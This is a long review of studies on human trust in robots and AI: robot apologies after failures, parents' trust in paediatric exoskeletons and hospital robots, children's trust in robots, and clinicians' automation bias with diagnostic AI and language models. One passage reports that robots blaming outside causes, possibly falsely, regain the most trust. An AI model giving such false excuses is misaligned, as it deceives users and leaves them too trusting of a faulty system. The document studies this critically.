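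*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) tracked people's trust in a robot as it succeeded, failed and tried to repair that trust. Thirty university students worked with a four-legged robot that had an arm, a speaker and a screen for a face. In one task it fetched foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it counted the bricks left in storage. After a success, it showed a glad face and gave a brief spoken confirmation. After a scripted failure, it showed a sad face, apologised aloud and asked for a second chance.

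| Average trust (0–100) | After success | After failure | After apology | Share of lost trust regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

The apology seems to have improved people's opinion of the robot's manner more than of its ability. In the fetching task, ratings of warmth fell to the mid-60s after the failure and rose to the high 70s after the apology. Ratings of competence fell from the 70s to the low 50s and recovered only to the low 60s. The overall trust score included statements about whether the robot was friendly and pleasant, so it could rise even if people still doubted it would bring the right brick.

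The robot gave the same apology after every failure, so the study doesn't show how much trust would have returned without one. Some trust may have returned because people had calmed down by the next questionnaire. The apology also combined a sad face with spoken words, so their effects can't be separated. After one failure, 90% of participants said they would give the robot another chance, but only 63% said so after two. Some participants said an apology was less useful than fixing the problem.

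Other research also suggests that verbal attempts to repair trust work less well after repeated errors. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes work by Esterwood and Robert in which no repair strategy restored trust to its earlier level after several violations. According to Kalluri's summary of *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, the same researchers found that apologies worked better when people thought a robot could feel emotion, and explanations worked better when people thought it acted intentionally. Anthropomorphism may therefore affect how much trust people regain after an error, even if it had little effect on their trust beforehand.

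### Regaining trust in a robot that is still faulty

Restoring trust after a robot's error improves calibration only if people's trust had fallen too low or the robot has improved. Suppose a user sees a robot make an error and then expects it to succeed 55% of the time, and an apology raises her estimate to 70%. If the robot succeeds 80% of the time, the apology has brought her estimate closer to its ability. If it succeeds 40% of the time, she already trusted it too much, and the apology has doubled the excess from 15 points to 30.

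Repairing trust may be justified for Roesler's puzzle robot, because people may well have overreacted to its one mistake. Participants had already completed three puzzles without an error, each taking at least 15 moves, so the robot had given at least 45 correct instructions. After the mistake, ratings of its reliability fell from 93.51 to 66.16 out of 100, though these ratings are not exact predictions of its success rate. By contrast, an apology from the pet feeder on the second day without food would have been dangerous if it had persuaded owners not to call for help.

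An explanation can give users a better reason to trust a robot again than an apology can, because it may contain information about the fault. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) includes messages for a robot that has made a wrong delivery. One attributes the mistake to a smudge on the robot's cameras and adds that a member of staff has cleaned the lens. If this is true, the user has a reason to expect better deliveries and knows what to check if the problem returns. Another message contains only an apology and a promise that the mistake won't happen again, which gives the user no evidence that anything has changed.

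An explanation can also restore trust when it is false. *When Robots Say No* cites an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions and then gave different reasons for doing so. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed something outside itself. Renewed trust is sensible if a blocked corridor caused the problem, since the robot's ability is unchanged. But a robot with faulty navigation could give the same excuse, and a user who couldn't check it would have no reason to become more careful.

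*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that people lose more trust when a robot breaks a promise than when it repeats an error after a simpler attempt to repair trust. This loss of trust can correct misplaced trust only if people notice the new error, and those who believed the promise have less reason to check.

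## Parents who defer to a robot about a child

A parent can defer to a robot about a child by letting it decide when to end a therapy session, or by no longer watching the child because the robot seems to be keeping them safe. The concern that parents will do this comes mainly from Borenstein, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Pediatric Robotics and Ethics*. They inferred from the staged fire, where volunteers followed a robot, that parents may be "inclined to defer judgment about a child's well-being to a robot". Nobody in that experiment had to decide anything about a child, and researchers studying parents have mostly asked for their opinions.

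### From a staged fire to a therapy session

Many of the volunteers told the researchers afterwards that the robot knew more than they did, or that it could not fail. If people believe this about a robot they met minutes earlier, parents might believe it about one that a clinic has chosen for their child. Borenstein and colleagues give the example of a robot coach that leads a child through exercises. The child shows signs of distress, but the parents let the session continue because they assume the robot knows better than they do when to stop.

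Some differences between the two situations make a parent at a therapy session less likely to defer than the volunteers were. The volunteers had to act quickly in a smoky building and had little to go on apart from the robot. A parent has more time, can stop the robot, and knows how the child behaves when something hurts. But a therapist may have recommended the robot, and a parent who ends the session early may worry about depriving the child of treatment. Borenstein and colleagues support the coaching example with two studies of automated decision aids from the 1990s, neither of which was about parents.

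They also argue that movable eyes and a human-like voice encourage people to see the robot as human-like, and therefore to expect it to look after the child's welfare. The parent then overestimates the robot's goodwill more than its skill, unlike someone who assumes that a robot with hands can grip. A human therapist will normally stop when a child cries, but a robot coach with a kind voice may be unable to detect the crying.

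However, Borenstein and colleagues don't think overtrust requires a human-like design. They write that a consistent, predictable machine also tends to produce it, because people begin to discount the possibility of failure. A treatment routine that demands little attention may have the same effect.

The risk is probably greater at home than in a hospital, where staff can keep a parent in the room or limit how long the robot runs. A child who takes an exoskeleton home will encounter stairs and uneven floors, and may go out in the rain. In 2016 the Japanese company Cyberdyne was already renting out its HAL exoskeleton and promoting it for children with disabilities to use at home. Borenstein and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect parents to watch constantly, since that could make the device too burdensome to use. So a parent who looks away may trust the device too much, or may just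 be busy with something else.

### Trust in a child who wears an exoskeleton

The first data came from a survey, published by Borenstein and colleagues in 2018, of 97 parents of children with a disability affecting movement, muscle control or balance. The main question was how much they would trust their child, when wearing a robotic exoskeleton, "to handle a risky situation, such as climbing stairs".

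| Answer | Share of parents |
|---|---|
| Very concerned | 4% |
| Somewhat concerned | 12% |
| Some concern, but would also trust the child | 22% |
| Would typically trust the child | 53% |
| Would completely trust the child | 9% |

The last two rows add up to the survey's best-known result, that more than 62% of parents would typically or completely trust their child in such a situation. The article concludes that overtrust "may be a problem". The abstract of Borenstein, Wagner and Howard's poster on the same survey, *A Case Study in Caregiver Overtrust of Pediatric Healthcare Robots*, calls it likely. The data support, at most, the article's more cautious wording.

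Although the survey question is mainly about trust in the child, Borenstein and colleagues suggest that parents accept greater risks for a child wearing an exoskeleton than they would for the child alone. The survey could not show this, because it did not ask how much parents would trust the child on the stairs without the exoskeleton. Parents whose son climbs the stairs every day with a hand on the rail might give the same answer with or without it.

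The article also contrasts the 62% with the 45% of parents who described their child as more cautious than other children. But these figures measure different things, and a child's caution is one good reason to trust the child. A later analysis of the same data found that parents who considered their child less adventurous reported somewhat more trust, with a correlation of 0.28.

It is also unclear whether these parents overestimated the device. The survey described an exoskeleton as a machine that can help with "walking or other types of movements" and linked to a picture of one made by Ekso Bionics. Ekso warns about stairs, but the maker of another exoskeleton, the ReWalk, says its device is meant for climbing and descending them, although that function is not available in the United States. A parent who had read about the ReWalk could reasonably have thought that exoskeletons can be used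 on stairs.

Parents also answered a question about what their child would try to do in the device. Most often they chose walking (83), followed by running (59), climbing (27) and jumping (16). Borenstein and colleagues point out that 102 of these 185 choices, or 55%, were activities that exoskeletons are not built for or that would put the child at serious risk. However, a parent can expect a child to try something without believing that the device makes it safe. One parent expected their daughter to overtrust the exoskeleton but did not overtrust it themselves, fearing that it would give her "false confidence" and that she would fall while running or climbing.

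The survey's best evidence of overtrust is the parents who both expected risky behaviour and trusted their child to handle it. The article doesn't report how many there were, but of the 97 parents, about 60 said they would typically or completely trust their child and 59 expected the child to try running, so at least about 22 must have given both answers. Even these parents may have meant that their child would try running and then sensibly give up.

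Some answers suggest that parents had not thought through how the exoskeleton might fail. About 14% said that the best response to a risky situation would be for it to stop working, but a sudden stop on a staircase could cause the fall that the exoskeleton was supposed to prevent. When asked how they would want to be told of the danger, 46% chose a phone call or text message. They may have planned to supervise from another room, but the question assumed that the exoskeleton could recognise danger and send a warning.

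### An unusual group of parents

The researchers advertised the survey in Facebook groups about assistive technology, special-education technology and parenting a child with special needs. They expected to wait weeks for enough responses but had them in two days. About three-quarters of the respondents were men, and two-thirds had a master's or other advanced degree.

Most surprisingly, 75% of the parents said their child had used a robotic exoskeleton. These devices are expensive, and a child would normally use one only in weekly or fortnightly sessions. When the researchers later surveyed clinicians who treat children with movement disabilities, only about 26% worked with any child who used one.

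Several things could explain such a high figure. Families who already used exoskeletons may have passed the survey on to one another. Other parents may have counted leg braces or similar equipment, because the survey's definition was broad. Borenstein and colleagues also say they could not fully prevent people from answering more than once. Whatever the explanation, the 62% can't be used as an estimate for parents in general.

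The survey also does not test the effect of anthropomorphism, because an exoskeleton has no face or voice. It looks a little like a pair of legs, but the child wears it, so a parent has little reason to treat it as a separate being with intentions. If these parents did overtrust the exoskeleton, causes other than anthropomorphism must have been enough.

### The gap between parents and clinicians

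The later survey, *Trust and pediatric exoskeletons*, compared the parents with 78 clinicians. The same team recruited them in late 2017 through a children's hospital system in Atlanta, a professional academy for cerebral palsy and developmental medicine, and Facebook. Most of the clinicians were somewhat or very concerned that a child would not use the device safely outside a clinic. The table shows average trust on a scale from 1 (very concerned) to 5 (complete trust), with the number of people in brackets.

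| | Parents | Clinicians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Had experience with exoskeletons | 3.77 (72) | 2.50 (20) | 1.27 |
| Had no such experience | 2.85 (24) | 2.33 (58) | 0.52 |

The gap was statistically significant for people with experience of exoskeletons but not for people without it. This does not show that inexperienced parents and clinicians agree, because with only 24 parents in the bottom row, the published averages and spreads are compatible with a true gap of anywhere from about zero to a full point. A rough calculation suggests that the gap is wider among experienced people, but the difference is only slightly larger than chance would easily explain.

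The two groups also answered different questions. Clinicians rated their trust in a child to use the device safely outside the clinic, while parents rated their trust in their own child to handle a risky situation. The parents' question sounds more alarming, so the wording alone should have lowered their scores, yet their scores were higher. But each parent was thinking of one familiar child, while the clinicians had to generalise about many. The parents' children were also older, averaging almost nine, compared with just under seven for the clinicians' patients.

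Parents counted as having experience if their child had ever used an exoskeleton, and clinicians if they worked with children who use one. A mistake in the wording of the question about experience may have confused some respondents.

Parents with exoskeleton experience reported nearly a full point more trust than parents without it, whereas experience made almost no difference among clinicians. One possible reason is that the parents had seen the device work only under good conditions, on a flat clinic floor with a therapist beside the child, which is how Ullrich and colleagues think overtrust develops. Another is that parents who already believed in exoskeletons were more likely to seek them out. The parents may also have learned from experience how carefully their child behaves. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because each person answered it only once.

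Part of the gap may come from a disagreement about children's behaviour. About 62% of the clinicians expected a child to try climbing in the device, compared with 28% of the parents. A parent who thinks her son will never attempt the stairs can be relaxed about his safety in the device without overestimating what it can do.

Only two questions were about trust in the exoskeleton itself, and they were given only to clinicians, who had to guess whether other people would trust it to keep a child safe. About 64% thought parents would, at least to some degree, and 41% thought the same of healthcare providers. These figures are clinicians' opinions about parents, not measurements of parents' trust.

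The right level of trust is unknown because neither survey recorded falls or injuries. The parents' higher score may reflect overtrust, since clinicians see a wider range of children and usually know more about medical devices. However, most of these clinicians had never worked with a child who used an exoskeleton, and some may have been too pessimistic.

### What hope for a treatment adds

Borenstein and colleagues suggest another cause of parents' overtrust, which would apply equally to a robot without human-like features. Parents may be so emotionally invested in a device as a possible cure that they don't examine its limits. They may also choose a robot over an equally good or better treatment because they assume a robot must be superior.

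Neither survey measured hope, but the parents' answers suggest that they wanted their child to join in with other children as well as receive therapy. When asked where they would like their child to be able to use an exoskeleton, 77 chose school and only 45 chose a hospital or other healthcare setting. One added that it should be any time the child was among peers.

Hope can lead a parent to accept a risk by making her misjudge the machine, which is overtrust, or by making her value its benefits more, which is not. Suppose that two parents know there is an 8% chance of a serious fall if their child wears an exoskeleton at school for a term. Both count the harm of a fall as 100 points. The first values the term at school at 5 points, so she would accept only a chance below 5%, and she refuses. The second values it at 10 points, which raises her limit to 10%, and she agrees. The second parent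 isn't overtrusting the exoskeleton, because she knows the risk as well as the first does.

A third parent also values the term at 5 points, and she agrees because she wants the treatment to work so badly that she persuades herself the chance of a fall is 3%. Unlike the second parent, she would refuse if she knew the true figure, so she is overtrusting the device. Researchers who ask only whether parents would allow something cannot tell the second parent from the third. They could if they also asked parents to estimate how often children fall in the device, and compared the estimates with a count of actual falls.

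Hope and human-likeness could also reinforce each other. A parent who longs for progress may take a robot coach's cheerful praise as evidence of it. Researchers could test this by giving families the same coaching program on a robot with or without a face, and asking parents beforehand how much they expect from the treatment. If hope is the main cause, optimistic parents should miss the coach's mistakes about equally often with both robots.

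### Health advice from a robot that speaks like a colleague

*A case study in designing trustworthy interactions* (2023) tested human-likeness more directly, although the advice was about a woman's own health. It showed 147 mothers a video in which Pepper, the humanoid service robot, screens a pregnant woman for depression. The robot looks at data from a phone app, gives her a questionnaire and talks to her about her answers. It then tells her that she is at high risk and suggests an appointment with a doctor, which she declines. The mothers rated how far they agreed with her refusal.

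The researchers made four versions of the video by varying how human-like the robot's speech was and how much the robot explained. In the human-like versions, the robot spoke as a member of the medical team who had feelings, with lines such as "I'm happy to see you today". In the others, it avoided "I" and attributed its actions to the medical staff and its designers. In the more transparent versions, it gave Mary's questionnaire score and the usual cut-off for seeing a doctor, and showed a chart of how much each of her answers in the app had contributed to its assessment.

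Human-like speech had no detectable effect on the women's trust or on whether they sided with the robot. This is weak evidence against an effect, because the speech also didn't make the robot seem more human-like. Everyone saw the same Pepper robot, which has a face, arms and hands, and the researchers suspect that its body largely determined how human it seemed. The study was also small. With about 70 women hearing each style of speech, it would have missed a modest effect on trust (d = 0.3) more than half the time.

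Explanations had a clearer effect. In an exploratory analysis, women who saw the more transparent robot agreed with it more, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.46). In the planned analysis, the four versions differed overall, but no two versions differed reliably after correction for multiple comparisons.

The transparent robot said outright that it had used Mary's tone of voice, yet most of the women who heard this did not mention tone when they described how it had reached its conclusion. The explanations made the women more willing to accept the robot's advice but not much better able to check it, which could be dangerous for a parent if the robot were wrong.

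The robot's judgement probably wasn't wrong in this case. Mary had scored 13 out of 30 on a questionnaire where doctors usually follow up scores of 10 or more, and seeing a doctor would have had little downside for her, so the women who agreed with the robot were giving sensible advice. To test overtrust, the study could have the robot reassure a mother whose answers showed that she needed help, or dismiss a symptom in her baby, and count how many women accepted its judgement.

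### Parents who meet robots in children's hospitals

Parents seem to like social robots in hospitals without being sure that the robots are safe. Kabacińska, Teng and Robillard (2025), in *Social Robot Interactions in a Pediatric Hospital Setting*, surveyed 56 parents and 15 children who had been to a children's hospital and showed them a video of a social robot. On five-point scales, the parents gave it 4.25 for likeability but 3.20 for perceived safety, close to the midpoint. The children's scores were a little higher, at 4.61 and 3.50.

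The safety score reflects how comfortable people feel about the robot, since the scale uses pairs of words such as "anxious" and "relaxed". Despite its name, it doesn't measure whether the robot could hurt a child or give bad advice.

These parents mostly wanted the robot as a distraction. Among them, 93% saw a benefit in distracting children from pain and 85% in distracting them during simple procedures. They worried that the robot might frighten some children, make too much noise, or take time away from the family. A robot that entertains a child in a waiting room gives no advice about the child's health, so parents are not relying on it for a medical judgement.

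Parents may reduce the benefit of a robot if they leave the child alone with it. Kabacińska and colleagues describe a small study by Okita and colleagues in which 18 young patients spent time with Paro, a robotic seal. The patients' stress and anxiety fell only when a parent was there too. A parent who relied on the robot to take her place would have overestimated what it could do by itself.

In a real hospital, many visitors ignore the robot. Leoste, Rakić and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction in Pediatric Healthcare*, observed 675 child and adult visitors at Tallinn Children's Hospital. When the robot was not introduced, 3.1% of visitors engaged with it, compared with 22.6% when posters explained it and 38.1% when staff helped people use it. Children engaged more often than adults in all three conditions.

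The Tallinn results differ sharply from those of the staged fire but don't contradict them. A family that walks past a robot in a lobby doesn't necessarily distrust it, since they may be on their way to an appointment and not need anything. The figures do suggest that a robot's presence alone gives it little influence over parents, and that staff may have much more. If a nurse introduces the robot, some of the trust parents show in it may be trust in the nurse and the hospital.

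Parents can also be suspicious of robots. Perella-Holfeld, Sallam and colleagues (2024), in *Parent and Educator Concerns*, surveyed 396 parents and educators in several countries about social robots in education. The respondents were highly concerned, though they also saw potential in responsible use. Their concern suggests that parents aren't eager to hand their children over to machines, but it doesn't rule out over-reliance, since Skitka's students relied too much on an aid even though they underrated it.

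Research on parents and medical AI without a robot body has not tested deference either. *Parental Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence-Driven Precision Medicine Technologies in Pediatric Healthcare* developed a questionnaire on how open parents are to AI-driven care for their children and related the answers to their concerns. But a parent may be very open to such care and still question a recommendation that seems wrong.

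### Children's own trust in robots

Parents also have to pay attention to what the child believes about the robot. Borenstein and colleagues expect children to be especially prone to overtrust, because they have little experience with robots and have learned much of what they know about them from television and the internet. Children are also less able to reason about the dangers of complicated devices, and teenagers are more inclined to take risks. If a child is sure that the exoskeleton will catch her, her parents' more accurate view helps only when they are there to intervene.

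The evidence that human-like features increase children's trust is weak. *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots* (Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2021) combined 20 studies of children aged 3 to 17. It separated social trust, such as telling a robot a secret, from competency trust, such as believing a robot is helpful or following its instructions. The table shows the effect of more human-like conditions on each kind of trust, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. The researchers analysed the two kinds separately, then together in one model.

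| Kind of trust | Analysed separately | Analysed together |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 0.18 (−0.02 to 0.38) | 0.18 (−0.05 to 0.40) |
| Competency | 0.17 (−0.07 to 0.41) | −0.26 (−0.45 to −0.07) |

Only the bottom-right figure is statistically significant and, contrary to the popular account, it suggests that children have less confidence in the abilities of a more human-like robot. Stower and colleagues suggest that a human-like robot may raise expectations it then fails to meet, or that children may associate a machine-like appearance with machine-like intelligence. But the estimate for competency trust went from positive to negative when the researchers changed the model, so it would be unwise to rely on either figure.

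The comparison also covers more than robots with and without faces. Some studies compared a robot with a human interviewer, and others compared a robot that made errors with one that didn't. Stower and colleagues counted the faulty robot as more human-like because earlier research had found that errors make robots seem more human. Most of the studies used the same small humanoid, NAO, so they provide little evidence about how children respond to different robot bodies.

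The studies were also far too small to reliably detect an effect of the size in the table. Those that compared separate groups of children averaged fewer than 40 participants, which gave them about an 11% chance of detecting it. For an 80% chance, a study would need roughly 500 children in each group. Stower and colleagues therefore describe their evidence as tentative.

For parents, the more practical question is whether children notice that a robot is unreliable. Psychologists study this with a task in which one speaker names familiar objects correctly and another names them incorrectly, such as calling a cup a ball. The two speakers then give different names to an unfamiliar object, and the child decides which to believe. A child with well-calibrated trust should choose the speaker who named the familiar objects correctly.

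The results with robots are mixed. According to Stower and colleagues, Geiskkovitch and colleagues found no consistent difference between preschoolers' trust in a reliable robot and an unreliable one, but their study had only 17 children. Weiss and colleagues tested a larger group, aged six to 17, in a shopping centre. A robot gave them a hint during a game, and its credibility fell significantly when the hint proved wrong. When a robot malfunctioned in a study by Zguda and colleagues, the children seemed either not to notice or not to care.

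When a robot misnames an unfamiliar object, the mistake has no obvious consequence, unlike a wrong hint in a game. A young child will often need a parent to point out the error, and a parent who has stopped watching won't be able to.

Children may also confide in a robot about as readily as in an adult. Stower and colleagues found no reliable difference in social trust across the studies that compared the two, which usually measured trust by how much the child disclosed. The estimate was imprecise, so a moderate difference in favour of the human remains possible. If children do confide this readily, they could tell a robot about a pain or a worry before they tell their parents. The parents would then depend on the robot to recognise that the matter was serious and to tell them, and a friendly manner is not evidence that it can.

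Children can also follow a robot's wrong answer when they can see the right one. In a 2018 experiment by Vollmer and colleagues, children aged seven to nine judged which lines matched in length while a group of small humanoid robots sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. The children made more mistakes than when they worked alone, and most of their wrong answers matched the robots'. Adults who did the task with the robots did not conform to their answers. All the robots looked alike, so the experiment didn't test whether less human-like robots would have had the same influence.

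The adults who resisted could see the lines for themselves, so their resistance offers limited reassurance about parents. In Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiment, adults only glimpsed each picture and often deferred to the robot. A parent deciding whether a child's discomfort during therapy is normal is closer to the adults in the drone experiment, because the parent can't settle the question by looking.

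## Clinicians who must choose between their own judgement and the machine's

Unlike worried parents, clinicians usually have the training to form their own answer and compare it with the machine's. This should protect them from overtrust, since wrong advice will often conflict with what they see in the patient. But when the two answers differ, they still have to decide which is more likely to be right, and they can harm the patient either by following the machine or by ignoring it.

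### Eleven cautious clinicians

*Clinician Perspectives on Autonomy and Trust in Robots for Pediatric Interventions* (Helmi, Sloane and colleagues) reports interviews from 2022 with 11 clinicians who treat children with motor impairments. Nine were physical or occupational therapists, and only three of the 11 had ever worked with a robot. The researchers described three robots and asked the clinicians whether they would trust each one.

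| Robot | Would trust it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| A person operates it remotely | 5 |
| It drives itself, but the clinician controls its other functions | 2 |
| It does everything automatically | 2 |

One clinician did not finish these questions, and another was unsure about all three robots. Two more said they would trust the second robot once they had learned to use it and practised.

Fewer than half of the clinicians would trust even the remotely operated robot, partly because they doubted the operator. One physical therapist worried about telling the robot to do something "dumb" and seeing it obey. The same therapist would never trust a robot completely, but added, "I would never completely 100% trust myself either." A paediatrician who pointed out that the operator could press the wrong button was one of the two who would trust the fully automatic robot, perhaps because it had no operator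 to make such mistakes.

The main finding is that clinicians were cautious, which fits the survey in which clinicians trusted children in exoskeletons less than parents did. But most of these clinicians were judging machines they had never used, and low stated trust does not rule out heavy reliance, as Skitka's students showed. The robots in the interviews moved around and rewarded children, but none produced an assessment of a patient that a clinician would have to accept or reject.

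### The odds in a disagreement

Suppose that a clinician has to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. She is right 85% of the time and the machine is right 90% of the time. Their errors are independent, so an X-ray that misleads her is no more likely than any other to mislead the machine. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. In 1,000 cases, the disagreements divide as follows:

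- the machine is right and she is wrong in 1,000 × 0.90 × 0.15 = 135 cases;
- she is right and the machine is wrong in 1,000 × 0.85 × 0.10 = 85 cases.

The machine is therefore right in 135 of 220 disagreements, or 61%. This is much lower than its overall accuracy of 90%, because most of its correct answers are ones she agrees with. She would still be right more often by following it when they disagree, but she would give up a correct answer in nearly four of every ten disagreements.

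The same calculation gives very different results for other machines.

| Machine's accuracy | Chance that it is right when they disagree |
|---|---|
| 97% | 85% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 85% | 50% |
| 75% | 35% |

A clinician who wrongly believes that a 90% accurate machine is 97% accurate will think it has an 85% chance of being right when they disagree, and may accept its answer with little thought. Her mistake is more serious if the machine is only 75% accurate on this type of patient, perhaps because its developers trained it on adults and the patient is a child. The machine then has only a 35% chance of being right, and she should keep her own answer. She could make this mistake even if she knew the machine's overall accuracy, because that figure is an average over many kinds of patient.

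Her own accuracy varies too. If the X-ray is clear and she is right 95% of the time on X-rays like it, the 90% machine will be right in only 32% of their disagreements. If the X-ray is blurred and she is right 60% of the time, the machine will be right in 86% of them.

In practice, the clinician's and the machine's errors are unlikely to be independent, because a faint fracture is hard for both to detect. Suppose that both are wrong in 60 of the 1,000 cases, rather than the 15 expected if their errors were independent. The machine alone is then right in 90 cases and the clinician alone in 40, so the machine is right in 69% of disagreements. Shared errors increase the proportion of disagreements in which the more accurate of the two is right, because they remove the same number of cases from each side. With the 75% machine, that proportion would increase for the clinician.

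Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. With independent errors, the clinician and the machine agree in 780 cases and are both wrong in 15 of them, about 2%. With the shared errors, they agree in 870 cases and are both wrong in 60, about 7%. A clinician who treats the machine's agreement as an independent second opinion will be too confident.

The hardest part of choosing between one's own judgement and the machine's is knowing how accurate the machine is. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals were using before anyone outside Epic, its developer, had evaluated it. When independent researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians see alerts one patient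 at a time, so they could not easily have worked out these error rates themselves.

The sepsis model also shows that a single accuracy figure can mislead. It correctly gave no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis, but there were so many of these patients that its false alerts far outnumbered its true ones. A clinician needs to know how often the machine is right when it gives the answer she sees.

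### Wrong advice on a screen

Most research on how clinicians respond to wrong advice from machines concerns text, alerts or marks on a screen, with no human-like face or body. Sánchez cites a 2012 systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt as documenting automation bias in the use of systems that support clinical decisions. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, describes cases in which computers wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from heart tracings. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of these cases, and 10% of them led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

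The best-known experiment is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), whose results Sánchez summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each one, they also saw a category that they believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

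| Radiologists' experience | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures do not show how often radiologists make such mistakes at work, because the study used no real AI system, the readings did not affect any patient, and the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the fall in accuracy reflects both the benefit of good suggestions and the damage from bad ones.

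*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes another experiment, in which wrong AI advice pushed the accuracy of 223 health professionals significantly below their baseline in a simulated diagnostic task. The article also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong advice more often. Some of this deference may be reasonable, since less accurate people should give more weight to advice, but it leaves the least experienced clinicians most exposed to the machine's errors.

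Clinicians can also be misled when a machine fails to flag a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues (2026), in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it compared the same readers with and without help.

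The calculation above assumes that the clinician has formed her own answer, but she may not form one when the machine marks nothing. If she passes quickly over an unmarked part of the image, she never realises that she and the machine might have disagreed. Skitka's students made the same kind of mistake when their aid failed to prompt them.

Checking a system's advice does not always prevent errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that people who verify less are more likely to follow wrong advice, but that some follow it even after viewing enough information to see that it is wrong. It also reports that more accurate systems increase automation bias, which makes their rare failures harder to catch.

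That is a real drawback of accuracy, but it does not prove that clinicians trust these systems too much. If a clinician who is 85% accurate always followed a machine that is 99% accurate, she would let through all ten of its errors in 1,000 cases, compared with the 150 errors she would make working alone. She would be overtrusting the machine only if she believed it could not make those ten errors, or if she could have caught them with reasonable effort and did not try.

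Machines can also improve care in ordinary use. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. The rate was 5.0 under the standard system, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. A radiologist who always rejected the machine's advice to protect her independence could miss some of the additional cancers found with AI support.

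### Physicians who consult language models

Physicians can also underuse a good machine. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions, or they may have asked poor questions, but the trial did not determine why the model helped so little.

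Planted errors produce the opposite problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

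Physicians who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average for the quality of their reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some flawed ones. If the whole gap came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower. Every physician had the training and access to AI advice, so the trial does not show whether flawed advice made physicians do worse than they would have without AI, or whether the training helped.

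The way a model presents its answer may affect how often physicians follow it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats. The last column of the table shows the share of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses that radiologists also gave, as a range where that share depended on whether the explanation was also wrong.

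| Format of the advice | GPT-4's wrong diagnoses (of 20) | Share that radiologists also gave |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5 | 25–31% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 4 | 30% |
| Ranked list of five possible diagnoses | 7 | 63–80% |

The table counts only the top diagnosis in each ranked list. In three of the seven cases where that diagnosis was wrong, the correct one appeared lower in the list, so radiologists could still find it. The ranked lists and step-by-step explanations were similar in length, so length is unlikely to explain the difference. Ranked lists are familiar in medicine, and the format may have made the model seem to have considered the alternatives properly. But GPT-4 was wrong about different cases in each format, and some of those cases may have been more misleading than others.

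Step-by-step reasoning produced the best overall results, with accuracy 12.2 percentage points higher than that of radiologists working alone. The ranked list produced no clear improvement.

Some of the radiologists who gave the model's wrong answer might have given it anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI system listened and suggested possible diagnoses, which appeared on the physicians' screens in some consultations and were hidden from them in the others.

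When the AI's suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% if they could not. More than two-thirds of the matching errors would therefore probably have occurred without the AI, and the 17-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Overall, the AI helped physicians, who included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. One researcher is affiliated with the company that makes the system, so an independent replication would be useful.

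Physicians may also judge a particular answer better if they have information about its reliability. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians saw ChatGPT recommendations, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's general test accuracy and a rating of each recommendation by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. This fits the calculation, in which a clinician needs to know how likely the machine is to be right about the case in front of her.

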